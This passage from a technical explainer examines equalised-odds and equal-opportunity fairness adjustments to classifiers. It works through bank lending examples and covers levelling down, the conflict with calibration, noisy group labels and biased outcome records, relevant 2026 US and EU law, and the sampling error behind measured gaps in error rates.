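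The bank's figures show that the result can be sensitive to the relative cost of the two errors. If lending to a defaulter costs three times as much as refusing a repayer, equal opportunity raises group B's TPR from 65% to 90% and leaves group C's at 90%. If it costs three and a half times as much, the common TPR that costs the bank least falls to 76%. The bank would then refuse 112 group C repayers whom it approves under the shared threshold. Group B would also gain less than at the lower cost ratio, so its gain cannot be the reason for group C's loss.

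Levelling down also happens with methods other than group thresholds. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The Fairlearn example used fair training on census income data, with the decision trees enlarged enough to distinguish the groups. The IBM example reweighted German credit data before training. Both narrowed the gap partly by reducing the better-off group's rate. A developer who reports only the gap would not notice this reduction. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods that improved equal opportunity did so by lowering the average TPR of every group.

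Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. A clinic that required a TPR of at least 75% would help Black patients just as much and leave white patients at 85%. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a gap between groups may remain. The objection is also weaker when the decision maker has a fixed number of places to give out, because a place one group loses can go to another.

### When the decision maker pays

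Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the losses from poor prediction to the decision maker, who can improve the predictions. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to assess a small group, and the group's reliable members then go without loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. If it predicts poorly for the small group, it also approves more of that group's defaulters and loses money until it collects better data. Equalised odds strengthens the incentive to collect that data, because poor prediction for one group worsens the lender's decisions about all the others.

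Suppose better data gave group B the same ROC curve as group C. Let one unit be the cost to the bank of refusing a borrower who would have repaid. Over its 1,200 borrowers, the bank would save about 11 units with no fairness requirement, 24 under equal opportunity and 84 under equalised odds. A data-collection project that cost 50 units would therefore be worthwhile only under equalised odds.

But the burden shifts to the decision maker only if the adjustment produces errors that harm the decision maker. In the bank's equalised-odds solution, group C's TPR stays at 90% and its FPR rises from 30% to 40%, so the bank loses money by lending to more defaulters. In the earlier two-group example, one group's TPR fell from 80% to 60%, so more people who deserved a "yes" were refused. In the cancer example, missed diagnoses harm patients, while the clinic may lose nothing.

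For the incentive to work, the decision maker must also be able to improve the score. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor may have no way to do so, and some outcomes remain hard to predict however much data anyone collects. The advice in the 2016 paper is to use the adjustment only when better features and data are no longer an option, but by then the decision maker can't respond to the incentive by improving the score. The argument is stronger for a regulator that imposes equal error rates on lenders over many years than for a developer who has to repair a finished model.

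### Similar people, different odds

Small and colleagues object to the two-threshold lottery, in which everyone between a group's thresholds has the same chance. In their solution for the credit data, white borrowers with scores from 25 to 50 have a 50% chance of a loan:

- A white borrower with a score of 49.5 has the same chance as one with a score of 25, who is 6.6 times as likely to default.
- A white borrower with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with a score of 25.

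This violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Small and colleagues also object that Black borrowers who score between their group's two thresholds have a 97.2% chance of a loan, a probability that no white borrower can have. They propose a criterion, equalised individual odds, under which any chance available in one group must be available at some score in every other group.

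Their remedy replaces the flat step with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper. They tried four shapes, from two joined straight lines to a fourth-degree polynomial. For given thresholds, each curve has the same average height as the step it replaces. The curve's steepness limits how much a small difference in score can matter. They then searched, for each curve, for new thresholds that would satisfy equalised odds.

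With the straight-line version, a white borrower's chance of a loan is about 19% at scores of 24.5 and 25, and about 89% at 49.5. Accuracy for white borrowers was 82.44%, compared with 82.42% for the flat lottery, and both methods left only negligible differences in error rates. Small and colleagues obtained similar results with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The smooth curves therefore reduce accuracy by almost nothing beyond the reduction from equalised odds itself.

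The four curves still leave some decisions to chance, so two people with identical scores can get different results. All four also widen the range of scores over which decisions are random for white and Asian borrowers. For white borrowers, the range grew from 25 points to between 42 and 68. Hispanic borrowers still have a single threshold, so they go from no chance to certainty at a score of 30. Strictly, this breaks the new criterion too, because a white borrower can have a 50% chance and a Hispanic borrower cannot. A developer who mainly wants to avoid random decisions may do better to accept a small gap in error rates.

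### The conflict with calibration

After the bank equalises its error rates at an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%, the same decision implies a different chance of repayment in each group. In group C, the bank approves 720 repayers and 80 defaulters, so 90% of its approved borrowers repay. In group B, it approves 108 repayers and 32 defaulters, so 77% repay. Of the people it refuses, 40% in group C would have repaid, compared with 20% in group B.

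The cause is the difference in base rates. For a group with base rate μ, the share of approved people who repay is

μ · TPR / (μ · TPR + (1 − μ) · FPR).

If two groups have the same true positive rate and false positive rate but different base rates of repayment, the share of approved applicants who repay must differ between the groups, unless the bank approves no defaulters or no repayers.

Calibrated scores face a similar constraint. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, extend the error rates to scores between 0 and 1. The generalised FPR, c_fp, is the average score of people with a negative outcome. The generalised false negative rate, c_fn, is the average amount by which the scores of people with a positive outcome fall short of 1. In a calibrated group, the two are linked:

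μ · c_fn = (1 − μ) · c_fp.

If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.8, 80 of them repay and 20 default. The score is 0.2 too low for each person who repays, a total of 16, and 0.8 too high for each person who defaults, also a total of 16. The two totals are equal at every score, so they are equal for the whole group.

In group C, where 80% repay, c_fn must therefore be a quarter of c_fp. In group B, where 60% repay, it must be two thirds. The bank's calibrated scores fit the formula, with a c_fn of 0.12 and a c_fp of 0.48 in group C, and 0.26 and 0.39 in group B. Better scores could not make the two pairs equal unless they predicted repayment perfectly. If c_fp were 0.30 in both groups, c_fn would be 0.075 in group C and 0.20 in group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that calibration and equalised odds are compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

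Base rate tracking is a strictly weaker condition than calibration. It requires only that the difference between the groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it still conflicts with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise that keeps the scores calibrated and equalises just one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two. Their method makes the better-predicted group's scores less informative. With probability α, it replaces a person's score with the group's base rate, and it otherwise leaves the score alone. The scores stay calibrated, because the people who receive the base rate are a random sample of the group. If g₁ is the worse group's cost, g₂ the better group's cost, and g₂* what the better group's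 cost would be if everyone in it received the base rate, then

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₂* − g₂).

The bank could not use this to help group B's repayers. Even if it gave everyone in group C the base rate of 0.8, their c_fn would rise only to 0.20, still below group B's 0.26. It could equalise c_fp by giving 40% of group B's borrowers a score of 0.6 regardless of their records, but that would raise c_fn for group B's repayers, who already fare worse, from 0.26 to 0.32.

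Pleiss and colleagues had mixed results on real data. When they equalised c_fn between women and men in an income-prediction task, the difference in c_fp grew. In a heart-disease task, they compared a weighted sum of the two error rates, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm. The sum was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older patients, so the method changed little. With COMPAS, they tried to give black and white defendants who did not reoffend the same average risk score. No calibrated solution existed, because white defendants would have needed scores that predicted worse than giving them all their group's base rate.

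They prove that no method that preserves calibration can reach the same equality with fewer errors. They still object to their own solution because it makes prediction strictly worse for one group and withholds information from people at random. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

The conflict matters most when a person reads the score, as a judge does with COMPAS. If a score of 0.6 meant different things for black and white defendants, judges would have a reason to take race into account. A bank that uses scores only for automatic decisions can keep the calibrated score and adjust the decisions separately.

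*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) offers another way around the conflict by letting the classifier refer some cases to another process. The classifier chooses these cases at random, in such a way that the remaining cases have the same distribution of scores in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the remaining cases also have equal base rates, so a single threshold gives equal error rates and makes each decision equally informative across groups. The bank would have to refer 44% of the applications in each group. What happens to those applicants depends on the other process, and the system as a whole still cannot equalise all of these measures.

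Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead assume that people respond to incentives. An institution could first equalise the error rates, then adjust rewards or penalties until the groups' base rates match. This resolves the conflict in their model, but the same decision may carry a larger fine or benefit for one group than for another.

### Whether to equalise error rates at all

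In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination and that equalising them can harm the people it is meant to protect. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and then applying one threshold to everyone. At the bank, 60% of borrowers who score 55 repay, regardless of group. Under equal opportunity, the bank approves such a borrower in group B and refuses one in group C. Each of these loans in group B costs the bank an expected 0.6 units more than a refusal would, and the borrower has a 40% chance of default.

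Their central point is that error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Groups with different distributions of risk will therefore usually have different error rates, even under a consistent standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose another 200 people from group C applied to the bank, all of them certain to default and easy to recognise. The bank would refuse them all, and group C's FPR would fall from 30% to 15% without any change in how the bank treats anyone else.

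Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the case for a single threshold depends on the quality of the risk estimates. A bank that judged applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and the same threshold for everyone but still refuse creditworthy people from minority groups in poorer areas. Recorded outcomes can also be biased, for example when police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel respond that developers should correct the estimates and the data, and that equalising error rates does not generally solve these problems.

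Defenders of equal error rates can reply that a bank with a profitable threshold has little reason to make those corrections. In the credit study, the race-blind rule already earned 99.3% of the maximum profit while black non-defaulters had a much harder time getting loans. An estimate can be the best available only because nobody has paid for a better one, and reliable applicants in a poorly measured group then bear the consequences. This reply is strongest where lenders could get better information. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports part of the reply by proving that, up to a margin, a more accurate classifier has less infra-marginality, overall and within each group.

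A different reply questions the view that calibration is all that algorithmic fairness requires. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. If so, equal error rates should not be rejected merely because they disturb calibration.

Error rates alone are not enough to determine whether a score is unfair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two cases. In one, the score combines a relevant record, such as a driving history, with group membership itself, which looks like profiling. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs between groups. The joint distribution of scores, outcomes and groups is the same in both cases, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result. Neither score satisfies equalised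 odds. Satisfying it in the wealth case means shifting scores by group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

They therefore treat a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate, without taking a gap as proof of unfairness or equal rates as proof of fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues also find such gaps useful for diagnosis, but warn against using them to decide which model to deploy.

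## What the method assumes about group membership, outcomes and the population

Hardt and colleagues assumed that a bank equalising its error rates across groups knows those rates exactly, and their case for the method is strongest when the score is close to the best possible. The method also depends on conditions that a larger sample or a better score would not satisfy. The bank must know each applicant's group and be legally allowed to use it. Its records must accurately show who would have repaid, and future applicants must resemble past ones.

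### Knowing each person's group

The bank needs to know people's groups both when it chooses the thresholds and when it applies them.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when some groups in the adjustment set are wrong but the group is correct at decision time. An employer might be in this position if it bought old records from a third party but could ask new applicants directly. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, they prove that the adjustment never widens the true difference in TPR or in FPR if two conditions hold:

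- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, mistakes in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's decision.
- For each outcome, the two groups' shares of wrong labels add up to no more than 100%, and neither share reaches 100%.

The first condition is plausible if, for example, a lender guesses race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. The second is mild, since it holds whenever fewer than half of the labels in each cell are wrong.

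The earlier two-group example shows the effect. The classifier had a TPR of 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and the exact adjustment brought group 0 down to 60%. Suppose the groups are equally large and a random share of each has the wrong label in the adjustment set:

| Wrong labels | Measured TPRs before adjustment | Group 0's true TPR after adjustment | Remaining gap | Group 0's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
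| None | 80% and 60% | 60% | 0 | 65% |
| 20% | 76% and 64% | 67% | 7 points | 70% |
| 40% | 72% and 68% | 75% | 15 points | 76% |
| 50% | 70% and 70% | 80% | 20 points | 80% |

Random mistakes in group labels mix the groups together and make them look more alike than they are, so the adjustment does too little. It also gives up less accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong group labels cannot increase the overall error in a balanced case like this one, where all four cells are the same size and the classifier does better than chance. This was usually also true in their simulations of unbalanced cases, though in one the error rose from 40% to 40.7%.

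If group membership is recorded wrongly, the adjustment can widen the gap between groups. Suppose groups 0 and 1 each have 1,000 people with a positive outcome, of whom 800 are approved in group 0 and 600 in group 1. If the records wrongly place 250 of group 1's 400 refused positives in group 0, the measured TPR is 64% (800 of 1,250) for group 0 and 80% (600 of 750) for group 1. Equalising the measured rates by refusing a fifth of group 1's approvals would lower that group's true TPR from 60% to 48% and widen the true gap from 20 percentage points to 32.

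Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on a survey of drug use with 1,885 records. They computed the adjustment using gender predicted from neuroticism and agreeableness scores, with a 40% error rate. For amphetamine use, the TPR gap fell only from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the FPR gap from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the FPR gap grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. It also grew when they used the true gender, so they attribute the increase to the small sample. In a second experiment, they gave wrong group labels only to people whose outcomes the model had predicted incorrectly, which breaks the first condition. On census income data, even a moderate share of these wrong labels made the gap much larger than it was without any adjustment.

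They leave mistakes at decision time to future work, but the same example gives an idea of the effect of such mistakes. If the adjustment set is perfect and a random 20% of new applicants in each group get the other group's rule, the TPRs are 64% and 58% instead of 60% in both groups.

When nobody has recorded a person's group, a developer can predict it from the person's other features. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, use the predicted probability of belonging to each group instead of a single guess. For demographic parity with yes-or-no decisions, each person's threshold is the average of the group thresholds, weighted by these probabilities. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to the first group has a threshold of 0.53. Equalised odds is harder because the outcome is unknown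 too. The developer must predict the probability that a person belongs to each combination of group and outcome, such as group B's defaulters.

Xian and Zhao show that the decisions are fair, apart from sampling error, if the predicted probabilities are multicalibrated, meaning roughly that they are right on average within many overlapping sets of people. Otherwise, the extra gap is at most twice the average error in a cell's predicted probability, divided by the cell's share of the population. Group B's defaulters make up 80 of the bank's 1,200 borrowers, or 6.7%. In the worst case, an average error of one percentage point in predicting who belongs to that cell would add 30 points to the gap. Small cells therefore need far more accurate predictions than large ones. Even a good predictor does little to help a group B applicant whose record looks typical of group C, because that person would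 face nearly the same threshold as group C.

### Permission to use the group

Group-specific thresholds treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting people for jobs or promotion. Congress was responding to "race norming", the conversion of test scores into ranks within each racial group, which government employment offices had used when referring job seekers to employers.

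The U.S. Code (1995) permits employers to act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, as long as they do not use it to discriminate. But if a hiring model's score counts as the result of an employment-related test, an employer cannot lawfully set different thresholds for men and women, however large the gap in error rates. Adding a lottery would not help, because it also changes the results. The law is less clear about a model that has been retrained to have equal error rates and does not use sex when scoring applicants.

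The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex and several other characteristics. If the bank's groups are racial, setting a lower threshold for group B is hard to reconcile with the Act. The main exception was the special purpose credit programme, which let lenders direct credit to people whom ordinary lending serves poorly.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has narrowed that exception. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published in April and took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule prohibits or restricts special programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. It also ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral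 policy has worse results for one group. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that it practically eliminates special programmes at for-profit lenders. Federal credit law therefore gives lenders less reason than a year ago to look for unequal error rates, and less room to correct them with race-specific thresholds.

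The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued over the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states still apply their own disparate-impact rules. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. Race-specific thresholds would be a clear example of such a choice.

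In the European Union, data protection law restricts developers' use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes an exception for work on bias. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Under *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Credit scoring and hiring systems generally count as high-risk. Among other conditions, providers must strictly control access to the data, set technical limits on its re-use, and be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The same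 amendments postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

This exception fits building an adjustment set and calculating thresholds. Ethnicity-specific thresholds also require the provider to record every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use, which fits the exception less easily. The provider might struggle to show that this recording is strictly necessary if fair training could close the gap without using ethnicity at decision time. Even if the provider may process the data, equality law determines whether it may treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

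### Outcomes that the records get right

Equalised odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, so errors in the records carry over into the comparison. Hardt and colleagues advise developers to choose a reliable outcome and warn that its measurement may be biased. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that selects patients for a specialised treatment. The hospital has no record of who needs the treatment, so it uses past healthcare costs instead. Some minority patients have had less access to care and have therefore cost less than equally sick majority patients. The minority patients it selects can then be sicker than the majority patients it selects, even though its decisions satisfy equalised odds when need is measured by cost.

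Suppose each group has 500 patients who need the treatment and 500 who do not. The records are correct for the majority but miss 200 of the 500 minority patients in need. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the patients whose records show a need and 20% of the others, so the measured gap is zero. Of the minority patients who need treatment, it selects 240 of the 300 with correct records and 40 of the 200 without. The true TPR is therefore 56% in the minority and 80% in the majority.

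Incorrect outcome records can also make an accurate classifier look unfair. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the records show the wrong outcome for a random 40% of the majority and 20% of the minority. A classifier that is right about everyone would appear to have a TPR of 60% in the majority and 80% in the minority, and a developer who equalised these figures would introduce errors. Akpinar and colleagues simulated record errors of this kind with fair training. When the error rates of the two groups' records differed more, the model agreed less often with the best possible classifier about people in the minority.

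Records missing at random do less harm. If a bank loses a random half of its files on group B's repayers, the share of those repayers above the threshold stays about the same. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in 2020 that training with an equalised-odds constraint can recover the best classifier when the data lack many of the minority's positives, under conditions that include equal base rates and equally noisy records across the groups.

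Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data this takes, using a simple seven-parameter model. With 300 training examples, the constrained model made the same decision as the best classifier for 84% of people on average. This rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, a model without the constraint did better if at most 20% of the minority's positives were missing. Group-specific thresholds gave very similar results to fair training in this setting, but the two could diverge when base rates differed or the data had other faults.

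Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so their outcomes are not missing at random. The 1,200 borrowers in the bank's table all received loans. Suppose that loan officers had approved 90% of the applicants in group C who would have repaid, but only 50% of those in group B. Suppose also that, in both groups, the new model approves 90% of the would-be repayers whom the officers approved and 20% of those whom they refused. The bank can check only the people with loans, so it measures a TPR of 90% in each group. The true TPR is 83% in group C (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%) and 55% in group B (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%).

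The American credit data in the 2016 paper avoid part of this problem because they count defaults on any account. Someone whom one lender refused still has a recorded outcome if another lender approved them, but the data contain no outcomes for people who could not get credit anywhere. To observe outcomes for these people, a lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses and accept the losses.

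### A population that stays the same

The bank calculates its thresholds once, so the error rates stay equal only if the scores of repayers and defaulters in each group keep the distribution they had in the adjustment set.

The bank's equalised-odds solution uses a threshold of 50 for group B and the two-in-three lottery between 46 and 70 for group C. If the vendor then changes the model so that every group B score drops by five points, while the same people repay as before, group B borrowers who would have scored between 50 and 55 are refused. Assuming borrowers are spread evenly within each score band, they include 15 of the group's 120 repayers and 10 of its 80 defaulters. Group B's TPR falls to 77.5% and its FPR to 27.5%, both 12.5 percentage points below group C's.

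| Change after the bank sets its thresholds | Group C: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 90% | 40%, 90% | 0 |
| Group B's scores fall by 5 points | 40%, 90% | 27.5%, 77.5% | 12.5 points |
| Everyone's scores fall by 5 points | 35%, 85% | 27.5%, 77.5% | 8 points |
| 200 obvious defaulters apply from group C | 20%, 90% | 40%, 90% | 20 points |

A gap between the groups can appear even when the change is the same for everyone, because the groups have different shares of borrowers near their thresholds. It can also appear when the model has not changed, as in the last row, which uses the 200 obvious defaulters from the earlier example of infra-marginality.

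Some changes in the population leave the TPR and FPR equal across groups. For example, if more people in group B default but the score distributions among its repayers and among its defaulters stay the same, the group's TPR and FPR don't change. The thresholds may no longer be the cheapest choice, though, because the bank chose them for a population with fewer defaulters.

A bank that wants to recalculate its thresholds has to wait for new outcomes, which took 18 to 24 months in the American credit data. The bank can see at once that group B's scores have fallen overall, but it can't tell from this alone whether the model now underrates repayers or the group contains more people who will default. Underrating repayers would open a gap in error rates and call for a lower threshold, while an increase in defaulters need not open a gap.

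The thresholds can also change who applies. If group B's lower threshold becomes widely known, more people in group B with scores just above 50 may apply, and the error rates will shift again.

### Two explanations for the same error rates

Correct groups, true outcomes and a stable population would not be enough to show whether a score is unfair. Hardt and colleagues prove this by turning the two cases described earlier, the driving record and the wealth score, into causal stories with identical statistics.

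In both stories, the group A and the outcome Y each take the value 1 or −1, and the groups are equally large. In the first story:

- The chance of a positive outcome in group a is 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other.
- The record X₂, such as a driving history, equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- The most accurate score is R* = A + X₂.

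In the second story:

- Wealth X₃ in group a follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its centre is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise.
- The chance of a positive outcome depends only on wealth and is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)).
- The most accurate score is R* = X₃.

Within each group, the score has the same distribution in both stories. In the first story, the record is centred on 1 for people with a positive outcome and on −1 for the rest. Adding a gives centres of a + 1 and a − 1, with the same probabilities as for wealth.

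A given score also implies the same chance of a positive outcome in both stories. In the first, the odds of a positive outcome are e^(2a) before anyone looks at the record, and a record of x₂ multiplies them by e^(2x₂). This gives odds of e^(2(a + x₂)), or e^(2R*). The second story gives the same odds based on wealth. The groups are also the same size in both stories, so the joint distribution of score, group and outcome is identical, as are the error rates at every threshold.

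The best score that satisfies equalised odds is R* − A in both stories. In the first, subtracting A removes group membership from the score and leaves the record. In the second, subtracting A raises or lowers people's scores by group, although only their wealth affects the outcome. Two people from different groups with R* = 0 each have a 50% chance of a positive outcome, but their corrected scores are −1 and 1.

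Both explanations would fit a data set that contains all three features and in which X₃ always equals A + X₂. To choose between the explanations, an investigator has to know what the features stand for and which of them affect the outcome.

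## How few examples distort error rates and thresholds

Hardt and colleagues ignored sampling error, the difference between a rate in the sample and the same rate in the whole population, because they assumed that groups and outcomes were "reasonably well balanced". But many groups are small and many outcomes are rare. The measured error rates can then be far from the true ones, so thresholds that equalise the measured rates can leave the true rates unequal.

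### The smallest cell sets the precision

A group's TPR is a share of its positives, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many positives the group has. If a cell contains m people and the true rate is p, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / m).

In about 95% of samples, the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

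A group of 400 people with a base rate of 10% has only 40 positives. If the true TPR is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063, so the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points. A developer could easily measure a TPR of 70% or 90%. The group's 360 negatives give a better estimate of its FPR, with a margin of about 5 points if the FPR is 30%. More records from other groups would not narrow either margin.

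Suppose the majority group has 1,000 positives and the same true TPR of 80%. The classifier is then fair to positives in both groups, but the measured TPRs will rarely match. Their difference has a standard error of 6.45 percentage points. The measured gap is the absolute value of this difference, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out, and the gap averages about 0.8 standard errors, or 5 percentage points.

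| Positives in the small group | Labelled people needed at a 10% base rate | 95% margin for a TPR of 80% | Average measured gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 400 | 12 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8 points | 3 points |
| 246 | 2,460 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 246 positives, which means 2,460 labelled people at a base rate of 10% or 24,600 at a base rate of 1%.

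Under the bank's shared threshold, group B has a TPR of 65% (from 120 repayers), with a margin of error of about 8.5 points, and an FPR of 15% (from 80 defaulters), with a margin of about 8 points. The TPR gap of 25 points is too large to be due to chance, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 34 points. The earlier solution with a tolerance of 5 points gave group B an FPR of 35%, with a margin of error of 10 points, twice the tolerance.

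*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a study of how to measure disparities when group labels are unreliable, notes that American Indian and Alaska Native respondents often make up less than 1% of a sample. It concludes that for groups this small, sampling error will probably outweigh the bias from the unreliable labels. In a sample of 2,000 with a base rate of 10%, a group with a 1% share would have about two positive examples.

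### Gaps and matches that arise by chance

Noise in either the TPR or the FPR can raise the measured equalised-odds gap. If the majority in the example also has a base rate of 10% and both groups have an FPR of 30%, the average measured gap rises from 5.1 to 5.5 points, although the true gap is still zero.

Adding more groups makes the problem worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. In their simulations, all six overstated the true variation. The paper also shows that the measured variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. A developer who doesn't subtract that squared error may sacrifice accuracy to fix a difference that does not exist.

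The bootstrap, a common way to express uncertainty, draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the measure on each. It can mislead when groups are small, because each new sample adds noise to rates that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true rate of 80%, and repeated this 1,000 times. None of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in rates between groups contained the true value of zero.

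They also trained a model to predict income from American census records. Its TPR appeared to differ clearly by race and by age when they used the ordinary intervals. After correcting for both layers of noise, they could no longer rule out equal TPRs. The smallest racial category made up 0.9% of the test data (roughly 130 people), and the oldest age band made up 0.1% (roughly 15 people).

Very small counts can also hide a real gap. If each group has a single positive, the measured TPR gap can only be 0 or 100 points. With true TPRs of 80% and 50%, it would be zero half the time. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, listed all 553,270,671 ways to distribute a classifier's results for 56 people across two groups' confusion matrices. As positives became rarer, the TPRs matched exactly more often, and the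 gap was more often undefined because a group had no positives.

That exercise treats every possible result as equally likely, including results that no usable classifier would produce. Brzezinski and colleagues also acknowledge that such a small total may exaggerate the effect. But they saw similar instability when they trained six kinds of classifier on 1,100-person subsets of the census data. At the lowest base rate they tried, 1%, a test set had only about four positives.

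Exact equality in the sample is also a poor target. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) give the example of one group with two positives and another with three. Without randomisation, the first group's TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two can be equal only at 0 or 1. If the groups also have two and three negatives, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds exactly only by approving everyone, refusing everyone, predicting every case correctly or predicting every case wrongly.

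Larger samples have the same problem. With 40 positives in one group and 1,000 in the other, the TPRs can match at every multiple of 2.5 points. With 999 in the larger group, they can match only at 0% and 100%, because 40 and 999 have no common factor above 1. Deciding some cases by lottery gets round this, but only within the sample.

### How many examples it takes to detect a gap

Woodworth and colleagues asked how much data would reliably distinguish a classifier with no equalised-odds gap from one with a gap of at least α. Their test flags a classifier if its measured gap exceeds α/2. It gives the right answer in both cases with a probability greater than 1 − δ if the number of labelled people satisfies

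n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × smallest cell share),

where log is the natural logarithm and the smallest cell share is the proportion of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. For a gap of 10 points (α = 0.1), a 5% chance of error (δ = 0.05) and a smallest cell with 1% of the population, the formula requires about 1,030,000 people.

The formula gives a sample size that is guaranteed to be enough, but its constants are loose, and far fewer examples will usually do. If the other cells are much larger, about 384 examples in the smallest cell give a margin of 5 points even at a true rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest. If that cell contains 1% of the sample, the full sample needs roughly 38,400 people.

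The formula is more useful for seeing how the requirement grows. Halving the share of the smallest cell doubles the number of people needed, and halving the gap quadruples it. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1% increases it by only a quarter. The number of examples needed to choose a post-training correction whose true gap is at most α grows in the same way as α and the smallest cell shrink.

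Woodworth and colleagues call the dependence on the smallest cell unavoidable as long as the gap compares rates within each cell. Measuring errors as a share of the whole population would weaken this dependence, but they reject that definition because it would permit arbitrarily unfair treatment of a rare cell. For example, if positives in group B made up 1% of the population, refusing all of them would count as an error of only one percentage point.

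### What a chosen threshold really achieves

Sampling error also affects the thresholds themselves, and therefore which people get a "yes".

In the group with 40 positives, a developer who wants a TPR of 80% can set the threshold at the 33rd-highest score among the positives, so that 32 lie above it and the measured TPR is exactly 80%. If the scores are continuous, the 40 scores divide the scale into 41 intervals. Averaged over all possible samples, a new positive is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals. Since 33 of them are above the threshold, the average true TPR is 33/41, or 80.5%.

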